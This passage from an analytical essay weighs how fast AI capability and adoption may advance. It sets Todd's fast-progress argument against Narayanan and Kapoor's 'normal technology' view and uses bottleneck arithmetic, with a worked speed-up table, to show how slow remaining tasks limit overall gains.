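From these premises, Todd concludes that four more years of existing trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many tasks that are hard to check. A more efficient learning algorithm could bring this about much sooner. Todd thinks finding one is probably a checkable task itself, and could happen in as little as a year.

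This last step is the boldest. Todd lists research taste, or judgement about which problems and experiments to pursue, among the few abilities that may be improving more slowly than average. If discovering the algorithm takes taste, the fast scenario depends on one of AI's weaker skills. Todd's best reply is that AI can make up for poor taste by running many cheap experiments, provided the results can be scored exactly. The automated search that beat GRPO worked this way. This approach may be enough, but that search only had to beat a common baseline, and the models in Epoch AI's test failed against a better one.

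### Narayanan and Kapoor on learning from the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also helped run the test with the two rejected papers, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that progress will spread slowly. A program can improve at chess without limit, they argue, because it can play itself and a lost game harms nobody. But much of the knowledge needed for practical work is unwritten and exists only inside organisations. AI developers therefore have to learn it through the use of their systems, separately in each industry and perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules and trade secrets stop them from pooling what they learn. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine or driving, caution slows the process further.

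This is mainly an argument against the deployment route, and a strong one. A hospital won't let a system practise on patients, and a law firm won't hand its files to a company that also serves its rivals.

The best answer to the problem of data shortages is that human employees face them too. A new nurse doesn't know the ward's unwritten habits and can't read another hospital's records, yet becomes useful within months. A model that learned as efficiently could learn thousands of workplaces separately and at the same time, without pooling their data. Models have started to improve over ten playthroughs of a board game, which is a small step in this direction.

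Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody has yet shown this in a workplace. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two with the highest scores on its index. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Narayanan and Kapoor could also point out that some knowledge takes a fixed time to gain, however clever the learner is. For example, if a drug's side effects take five years to appear, even a perfect learner has to wait that long to observe them.

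### The hardest remaining task

AI could also become superb at most of a job and still speed up the whole job less than one would expect. Suppose an architect spends 100 hours on a house, 90 of them on drawings, calculations and forms, and 10 on visiting the site and settling disagreements between the clients. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, it takes 9 hours, but the second part still takes 10. The project then takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster (100/19), and the second part has grown from a tenth of the time to more than half.

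If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, the work as a whole becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/s) times as fast.

| Speed-up of AI's share | AI's share is 50% | AI's share is 90% | AI's share is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
| Without limit | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |

The economist William Baumol applied similar reasoning to whole economies in the 1960s. The Gradient illustrates it with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. Writing essays a hundred times faster might only double the economy's output, because essays can't replace houses. The doubling follows from the table if each product takes half of the work and people want the two in fixed proportions. Similarly, if a scientist has to read papers and then pipette fluids by hand, reading instantly doesn't speed up the pipetting.

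By Cotra's calculation, researchers at Anthropic may be working ten times faster, yet progress has only doubled, because experiments still need computing power and its supply has not grown tenfold.

People who expect progress to spread quickly have two good replies. First, a job that goes 5.3 times faster or an economy that doubles is still an enormous change. Second, the slow parts don't have to stay slow. Automating 99 percent of a job instead of 90 raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100, so the last few tasks are very valuable to whoever automates them, and companies will put their effort there. The Gradient's list of obstacles shows that AI can later succeed at tasks it once failed at. In 2023 it quoted forecasters who counted walking robots and AI drivers among the field's failures, and both now work.

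But because of this arithmetic, a company still can't conclude from superhuman drawings and calculations that houses will go up a hundred times faster. The claim that AI will transform the economy at that pace needs evidence that AI can also speed up site visits and dealings with quarrelling clients, or that houses can be built without them.

### Ability and adoption

A domain can also lag because people don't use technology that already works. The Gradient cites the London Underground, which employs well-paid drivers although the technology to replace them wholly or partly has existed for decades. Better AI wouldn't change that. As a rough test, slow adoption is the cause if the system could do the job were it free, legal and welcome.

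By this standard, AI companies provide the clearest evidence of a lag in ability. Their researchers are eager to use agents and can change their own working methods, so resistance to new technology can hardly explain why OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Elsewhere, gains in ability and adoption are harder to tell apart, and adoption sometimes moves quickly. Todd reports that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. Ken Griffin, who runs a large hedge fund, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later, he said that agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken staff with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months. The models had improved in the meantime, so this was partly a gain in ability that adoption followed almost at once.

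On the deployment route, slow adoption also slows gains in ability. A hospital that keeps an AI system off its wards produces no record of the mistakes it would make there, so the next version would make them too. The research route largely avoids this problem because an AI company can let its agents run experiments without a customer's permission. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, although Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.
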